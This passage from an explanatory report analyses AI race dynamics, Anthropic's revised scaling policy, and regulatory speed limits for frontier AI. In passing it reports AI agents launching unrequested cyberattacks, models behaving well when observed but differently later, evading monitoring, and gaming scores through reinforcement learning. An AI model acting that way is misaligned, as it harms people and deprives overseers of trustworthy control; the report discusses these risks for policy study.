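| 20% | 1.7% | No |

Even the most patient firms in the table are far below the 15 percent at which constant racing stops being an equilibrium. Patience makes pacing possible for them, but they could still end up racing. The model also requires the discount rate to exceed profit growth in a race, because otherwise a firm's value would be infinite. AI companies' revenue has recently grown much faster than any plausible discount rate, so these cutoffs are not estimates for real companies.

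Hidden progress makes pacing harder. In another version of the model, a firm sees its rival's systems only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm that races secretly can build a lead during the lag and keep it after its rival responds. With a constant hazard of 3 percent, the formulas imply that the example firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is shorter than about eight months. At 5 percent, the limit is about three years.

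Lags of several months do occur. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Outside evaluators with access to internal models would shorten the effective lag if they could tell rivals what they find. They would not help in the region where racing is the only equilibrium, because firms there would race even if they could see everything.

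### When the catastrophe cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the much more pessimistic result that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the race, however patient the players are. The paper uses real-options theory, which studies when to make an irreversible investment that can be delayed.

Two players can each launch an artificial general intelligence at a cost I. With probability π it works safely and the first to launch wins a prize V. Otherwise, both players suffer a loss D. If the winner takes everything, a player compares these payoffs:

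launch first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

let the rival launch: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same for both launches, so it cancels, and the player launches whenever πV is greater than I. Discounting makes no difference because the two launches being compared would happen at the same moment.

Suppose I is 1, π is 90 percent and D is 100. A player will launch for any prize above 1.1, although launching has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is above 12.2. With a prize of 5, the expected payoff is −6.5 from launching first and −10 from letting the rival launch. Tan calls the range between 1.1 and 12.2 the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper end to 23.3 and leaves the lower end at 1.1, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players launch at an expected loss.

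Players who think they are safer than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. If the player in the example believes that the rival's system has only an 85 percent chance of being safe, launching first reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 5. That outweighs the downside of launching, so the player would launch even if the prize were worthless. Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI but acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field.

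### The assumption that separates the two results

In Tan's comparison, a player that holds back still faces the same danger, because the rival launches instead. Holding back can reduce the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the rival may slow down in response.

A small addition to Tan's model shows how much depends on this assumption. Let q be the chance that the rival also holds back if the player does, and suppose that neither gains or loses anything in that case. The player then launches only if

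πV − I > q × (1 − π) × D

| Chance that the rival also holds back | Smallest prize worth launching for |
|---|---|
| 0% (Tan's assumption) | 1.1 |
| 10% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 6.7 |
| 100% | 12.2 |

The catastrophe matters again as soon as q is above zero, and the suicide region disappears when q reaches 100 percent. Tan obtains the same result for a nuclear standoff in which a country preserves the peace by not striking first.

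Tan argues that AI is different because the race is already under way and each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. This may describe two governments that can't observe or trust each other, but it is an assumption about how rivals behave and doesn't follow from the fact that both would suffer the catastrophe. Throughout the suicide region, both players would be better off if neither launched.

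If the assumption is right, patience will not help, and someone has to change the payoffs. Tan proposes sharing the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48 percent of it for the players to wait as long as a planner who counted both their losses. Tan also proposes making each player post a deposit that it forfeits if it launches without a safety certificate. To have the same effect, the deposit would have to be twice the loss from catastrophe, which Tan concedes nobody could pay. A smaller deposit would still discourage some launches.

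The idea that rivalry erodes safety predates both models. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes a race in which developers decide how much safety to give up for speed. Each developer chooses only once, so none can observe a rival's restraint and respond to it. Patience has no role in this model because there are no later choices for it to influence.

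### Races in which stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), considers two firms that advance at full speed until they stop, after which they can never restart. The danger comes only from advancing, so it is a step risk and ends when both firms have stopped. Firms that have stopped keep earning money from the technology they already have.

A firm weighs the percentage by which a little more technology would raise its profit against the chance that developing it would cause a disaster. If two firms can see each other stop, neither goes beyond the point where the chance of disaster first equals the percentage gain in profit for equally advanced rivals. The discount rate has no effect on this limit, because more technology raises all later profits and a disaster destroys all of them. Pure time preference dropped out of Jones's first model for the same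 reason.

Rivalry can still lead firms to stop much too late. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative settings, a firm whose rival never got started would stop after 1.9 periods, with a 44 percent chance of disaster by then. Two equal rivals would stop together after 3.5 periods, with a 78 percent chance. These probabilities are far higher than most estimates for AI, but the increase from 44 to 78 percent comes entirely from competition for market share.

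If two rival firms are each slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. A firm that stops first falls behind until its rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime because the rival is still advancing.

The outcome also depends on trust when each firm thinks its rival might be a type that will never stop. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms might stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two firms that are both willing to stop almost always do.

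At moderate levels of trust, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can sometimes make things worse. Each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so it may prefer to let the other stop first. Very fast news solves this problem, so a large improvement in monitoring would work in some cases where a modest one might fail.

### Anthropic's changed commitments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, shows how competition can affect a company's commitments. In the original 2023 version, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from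 what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone". In the extended version of Tan's model, that amounts to believing q is close to zero.

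Besides rivalry, Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to ambiguous evidence about whether its models had become dangerous and to a political climate opposed to regulation. Some of the protections might also be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers is not currently achievable.

The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes the lead is significant. If all its competitors at that level have strong protections, it will delay until its own are at least as good. The policy requires no delay when a close competitor has weak protections, which is when a firm has the least reason to wait,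 according to the models of competition.

Anthropic's own account is good evidence that rivalry changed a written commitment, but weaker evidence that it changed what the company did. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and did not say it had cancelled a planned pause. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

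Anthropic has since delayed some of its work without an agreement. Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also put off the training run due in November by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new advanced models. Six weeks is more than three times as long as the firm in the opening example would wait. Anthropic may have a more secure lead than that firm, expect to lose less by coming second, or care about more than profit.

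Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see the new one. An unverifiable delay can still reduce danger, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to slow down. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from AI companies worthless. If rivals agree, the change has also made a later agreement harder to reach, even if the original promise was unrealistic.

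### When patience is enough

A patient firm can wait safely on its own if it has no close rival or knows that its lead is secure. It may also slow down alone if racing is so dangerous that a leader would gain by slowing even when its rival is committed to racing. In the example, this required a hazard above 15 percent a year. Firms that disagree about the danger may respond differently.

At moderate levels of danger, an agreement might work without penalties, because each firm would want to pace itself if it expected the other to. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, though Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. For firms willing to pace themselves if others do, reliable information about each other's internal models could matter more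 than fines.

Penalties are needed when the firms would lose too little from a disaster to slow down voluntarily. Suppose the hazard in the example is 1 percent a year. If we ignore what a firm gains when its rival is shut down, the firms could sustain pacing only if a regulator had about a 1.5 percent chance each year of permanently closing a firm that races. To make a leader slow down even when its rival keeps racing, the chance would have to be about 14 percent. Weak enforcement can therefore support an agreement that firms already want, but enforcement must be far stronger if they expect each other to cheat.

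A national regulator can impose such penalties only on companies within its reach. Because the American lead over China is short, Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. No world authority can punish a government that cheats, so an international agreement would have to rely on each side's ability to see the other's progress and respond.

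## Learning before advancing, and rules that set the pace

Even if every rival accepts a slowdown, it achieves little unless people learn something from it, such as whether the next system is dangerous or how to make it safer. The value of a delay depends on where that knowledge comes from and how quickly it arrives.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a company can launch an AI system this year or next year, and nobody can withdraw it after launch. There is a 90 percent chance that the system is safe and benefits society by 10 units a year. Otherwise, it does 50 units of damage a year. If only these two years count, launching now is worth 9 − 5 = 4 units a year on average, or 8 in total.

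Now suppose researchers will know by next year whether the system is safe, even if nobody has launched it. A company that waits will launch only a safe system, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting is better, although launching now also has a positive expected value. If the researchers learned nothing, waiting would be worth only 4, so the option value of waiting, which is the value of being able to act on their findings, is 9 − 4 = 5.

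Waiting is better only if the launch is irreversible. If the company could withdraw a dangerous system, it should launch immediately, gaining an average of 4 this year and 9 next year. When the launch is irreversible, waiting is better at any discount rate below 25 percent a year, but a manager who looks only one year ahead will launch, because launching gains 4 in that year and waiting gains nothing.

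### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

In this example, the evidence arrives with time. When evidence comes only from building or using a technology, waiting teaches people nothing. Suppose the company instead launches at a tenth of full scale, which reveals whether the system is safe. It gains 0.4 this year. Next year it gains 9 on average from expanding a safe system and loses 0.5 on average from a dangerous one that it cannot withdraw. The total is 8.9.

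| Choice this year | Evidence arrives with time | Evidence comes only from use |
|---|---|---|
| Launch fully | 8 | 8 |
| Launch at a tenth of full scale | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Wait | 9 | 4 |

Learning favours delay only if it comes from waiting, whereas learning by doing favours a small first step, as long as the damage is also small. If a small launch of a dangerous system caused the full damage of 50 a year, the trial would be worth −0.1, less than any other choice in the table. A trial also has to reveal the danger, and it may fail to, because an AI system that behaves well under close observation may behave differently later.

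*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) summarises two economic models of regulation that differ in a similar way. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that adoption should be gradual when society learns about a technology's risks over time. Joshua Gans found that faster adoption is generally better when people learn from adoption itself.

AI development involves both kinds of learning, and the balance between them can change. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Looking for signs of misalignment in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show many of the relevant faults, so researchers could use extra time well without first building stronger models. If this is right, developers have already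 done much of the necessary learning by doing, and the case for waiting is stronger than it was in 2023.

### A speed limit that adapts to evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask how a regulator should control a company when both kinds of learning matter. In their model, the company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale it back down. Nobody knows at first whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. The company may learn more than the regulator. It may also care less about the harm, or gain more from success, than society does. The regulator can use caps, taxes or a mixture of the two.

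To find the best rule, the regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own evidence. It uses that path as a cap and adjusts it as evidence arrives. The company can operate anywhere below the cap without a charge.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. No rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator could achieve by running the technology itself, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The cap never does worse than that result. The company is more eager to advance than society is, so if it stays below the cap, it has either learned something worrying or wants to keep its options open. Society benefits from its restraint in both cases.

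In the two-year example, suppose the company counts only a fifth of the damage. Launching now is worth 16 to it and waiting is worth 9, so it will launch now unless someone stops it. An adaptive limit would forbid a launch this year and allow one next year if the evidence was good. A tax on early launches could have the same effect, but the regulator would have to guess how high to set it. A tax of 8 would stop this company, but a company that ignored the damage completely would pay up to 9 to launch now.

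If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit has a second advantage. Among the rules that offer the best guarantee, it is the only one the regulator will never want to replace. Another rule might offer the same guarantee but charge companies for stopping short of the limit. The regulator would later want to drop that charge because it discourages restraint, and a company that foresaw this could change its behaviour to influence the new rule.

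A regulator that knows a lot about the company might do better on average with another rule, because the proof concerns only the worst case. The proof also assumes that the company is too eager to advance. If a company collected few of the benefits but bore most of the harm, it might advance too slowly, and a cap can't speed it up. The model includes no rivals to the company, so the regulator can wait as long as it likes for evidence.

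### Two promises and twelve months of lead

In Gan's model of an 18-month sprint, the scarce resource is months of lead over a rival. A regulator promises to cap the danger in any month and to ensure that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the American leaders stopped, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The regulator has to make both promises without knowing how much danger a month of safety research removes.

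Gan's scenario caps the combined hazard from three companies at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent each. Without safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use, about 57 times the cap. To meet the cap, safety research has to halve that hazard about 5.8 times, since 2^5.8 is about 57.

At the productivity Gan assumes, a lab that put all its compute into safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving. This is only 2.74 times the usual pace, although safety research would get 20 times its usual share of compute, because Gan assumes that half of normal safety progress needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns. The 5.8 halvings would therefore take at least 17.2 months, and the lab has 30 months (18 + 12). The work would take proportionally longer if safety research were less productive. Below 0.57 (17.2/30)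 of the assumed productivity, it would take more than 30 months, and no rule would let the lab keep both promises.

A productivity of 0.57 would not be enough in practice, because it leaves no compute for building the models. Gan's solution is to spend a year only on safety research and then follow the normal path of development. By the end of that year the lab's compute has quadrupled, so the capability research that would have taken half of it now takes one eighth. The other seven eighths stay in safety research, and every model arrives exactly a year late.

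Both promises hold under this policy if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level. The policy needs more than the minimum mainly because advancing adds step risk to the state risk of running each model, which requires one more halving. At that productivity, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, while full speed carries a 75 percent risk even at the assumed productivity.

The policy relies on early safety research remaining useful for later models. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end of the sprint, the productivity needed for learning first would rise from 1.2 to about 2.2 times the minimum, which is more than Gan assumes.

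All these inputs are judgements rather than estimates. The 75 percent, the 18 months and the year of lead come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the shapes of the curves. The assumed productivity is the value that makes the model reproduce the group's guess that careful regulation would cut the risk to about 40 percent. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and the regulator lowered the cap in proportion, the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 would stay the same. But nobody knows whether the real productivity is above or below them.

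### How the horizon changes the verdict

The table compares customers' losses from learning first with their smaller losses under two other policies, over two years and over five. The last column gives the risk if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

| Policy | Productivity needed | Two-year services lost | Five-year services lost | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then give spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 100% | 13% | 2% |
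| Learn for 7.5 months, then split spare compute | 1.00 | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |
| Learn for 12 months, then give spare compute to customers | 1.08 | 51% | 4.7% | 9% |

The percentage losses are lower over five years because the total value of services grows faster than the amount lost. If services at full speed are worth 100 over the first two years, they are worth 1,365 over five. The safest policy loses 100 over two years and about 177 over five. If the same growth continued for ten years, its loss would be about 0.4 percent.

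Gan reports lost services and catastrophe risk separately. A rough way to combine them is to assume that customers get nothing after a catastrophe. Under that assumption, full speed delivers about half of the possible services on average over two years, while learning first delivers none. A planner with a two-year horizon who cared only about services would choose full speed despite a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Over five years, full speed delivers about 27 percent and learning first about 80 percent, even at the lower productivity of 0.69.

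The better choice also depends on the size of the risk. If full speed carried a 10 percent risk, it would deliver about 90 percent of five-year services, while learning first would deliver at most 87 percent. A five-year planner would then choose full speed too, but a ten-year planner would still learn first. These comparisons leave out the people a catastrophe would kill, so they understate the case for learning first.

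### When to pause, and what happens if research fails

In Gan's model, a month of safety research is most valuable at the start of the sprint, because it protects against nearly all the danger still to come and the early models are fairly safe to run in the meantime. By about month 16, a pause at the usual level of safety research adds more danger than the research removes.

If the lab pauses for 12 months at the start and moves its capability compute into safety research, the risk falls from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start leaves a lower risk. In Bostrom's model, a brief pause near the end is best, because researchers then have a powerful system to study. Gan tests this by assuming that safety research triples in productivity as models improve, while half of the early knowledge fades. The best pause then starts in month 9 and leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an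 immediate pause. In that case, the starting month matters much less than whether the lab pauses at all.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. In that case, fixed limits on capability research, set to use the full year of lead, would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Making labs do their research with older models would raise it by 16.8 points, because this slows progress most in the last months, which are the most dangerous.

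An early 12-month pause would still lower the risk by 4.7 points. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the lab passes through the later stages faster. The 4.7-point reduction depends on the assumption that hurrying does not make each advance more dangerous. If it does, the accumulated compute could cause the pause to raise the risk instead.

A cap on danger leaves the length of the delay uncertain, and the delay can be very long because the lab has to wait until its models are safe enough. In Gan's scenario, a rule that slows the lab just enough to stay under the cap takes 12 months of lead at the assumed productivity, 25 at half that productivity and 52 at a quarter. A rule that fixes shares of compute sets the dates in advance but leaves the danger unknown.

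A monthly cap is also less strict than it sounds. If the hazard stayed at 0.0492 for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The policies in the table have a much lower chance only because they stay well below the cap most of the time.

The extra compute for safety research has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan's companion paper finds that it should usually come from customers if they can use the compute that capability research frees up when the sprint ends, because slowing that research would delay their gain. But one leading lab's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than paying customers. With that much compute outside customer use, taking the extra from capability research would sacrifice less.

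### The proposals of 2026

The idea of a speed limit for AI is older than these models. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that governments or companies could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. Detailed proposals followed in 2026.

| Proposed by | Rule | What inspectors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A temporary pause, with all compute serving customers | That nobody trains or improves models |
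| AI Futures Project | Minimum shares of compute for customers and published safety research | How companies use their compute |
| AI Futures Project | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Which models do the research |
| AI Futures Project | A cap on each company's existential risk | The risk itself |
| Amodei | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successors | Which models do the research |
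| OpenAI | No progress past a capability limit without adequate safeguards | Capability, and whether people can monitor the models |

In August, the AI Futures Project presented its rules as options to adopt roughly in order of difficulty, with a choice between the compute shares and the age limit on research models. It considered a risk cap the best option in principle, because a cap rewards anything that makes AI safer, including safer but less efficient designs. But assessors would have to estimate risks that nobody can measure, while companies pressed them for low figures. A cap on near-term risk also gives companies little reason to do long-term safety research. By December, Lifland wrote that the group preferred limits on the compute used for AI research.

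Shares of compute are easier to check, but a company could label capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that used its safety share to improve capabilities would then be funding work that its competitors could use. However, companies might keep their most advanced methods out of safety experiments, making the research less useful.

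Fixed shares also provide most of their extra time while models are still weak. The AI Futures Project considers this a flaw, since stronger models could help more with safety research. In Gan's model it is usually an advantage, because early knowledge protects every later system. The disagreement depends on how much of what researchers learn from one model applies to the next.

In September, Amodei called for pacing after AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for. The incident involved OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. In the second essay, Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

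Lifland estimates that the waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest the rule would provide much less time than Gan's year of learning.

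On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something they cannot understand. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the first limit would depend mainly on whether people can monitor the models. Altman and Brockman would base the limits on perplexity (how well a model predicts text) and other tests.

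Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December that pretraining loss, which measures the same thing, doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. In figures reported by IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and a capability score of 137, while its o3 had a higher loss of 0.902 but a score of 149. A minimum loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure. They might rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to maximize scores instead of doing what people want.

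Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with outside auditors, checks on whether models can evade monitoring, and a waiting period like Amodei's. Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against using loss alone, which OpenAI did not propose. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The larger gap is that OpenAI has not said who would enforce the limits.

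A government can also preserve its ability to slow AI later without slowing it now. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines which developments would remove that option. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few can run the finished model. Its weights fit in about a terabyte, and no country could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore classes the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, along with discoveries that reduce the compute needed to train one. Tracking chips is easier while most of them are in a few large data centres, so waiting to track them could make the option of slowing AI much harder to preserve.

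### Objections to pacing

Pacing may protect the companies already in front. If nobody can release a stronger model, the leaders can keep selling the best existing ones, and an agreement among them to slow down could resemble a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination raise legal problems and would need government support. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". Some readers saw the September essay as marketing before Anthropic's share listing.

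How serious this is depends on the rule. A limit that applies only to the most capable models lets smaller companies catch up, and OpenAI's 2023 proposal would have exempted developers below a high threshold from licences and audits. Requiring expensive risk assessments from every company would favour the largest ones.

A second objection is that slowing AI delays its benefits. The think tank IFP lists faster growth and new cures among these benefits. It would restrict automated AI research only if that research crossed thresholds that signal severe risk. Companies could then move resources towards serving customers and finding new uses for AI. Under this approach, people would lose fewer benefits if the danger never appeared, but regulators would have to recognise the threshold before labs passed it.

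If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the world's 62 million deaths a year, a four-month delay would mean about 2 million more deaths. A 0.025 percent chance of killing everyone now alive would cause the same expected number of deaths. The delay would therefore save lives overall if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.025 percentage points, or by more than 0.25 points if AI would prevent every death. A waiting period might reduce the risk by that much, but only if researchers use the time well.

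Other critics think the proposals are too weak. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that when Anthropic leads the field in order to raise safety standards, it also encourages rivals to build superintelligence faster. Leading for this reason is not worth it if even the best standards are inadequate.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether companies are slowing down. OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Its perplexity figures come from tests on private code, so outsiders can't check them. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, which it described as a business risk. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay.

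Evaluators inside the companies could check training dates, compute use and which models do research. They could not directly observe how much danger a month of safety research removes, although that knowledge would be valuable in Gan's model. If evidence ruled out any productivity below the assumed level, instead of only productivity below 0.69 times that level, customers would lose 4.1 percent of five-year services instead of 13 percent under whichever of Gan's policies keeps both promises with the smallest loss.
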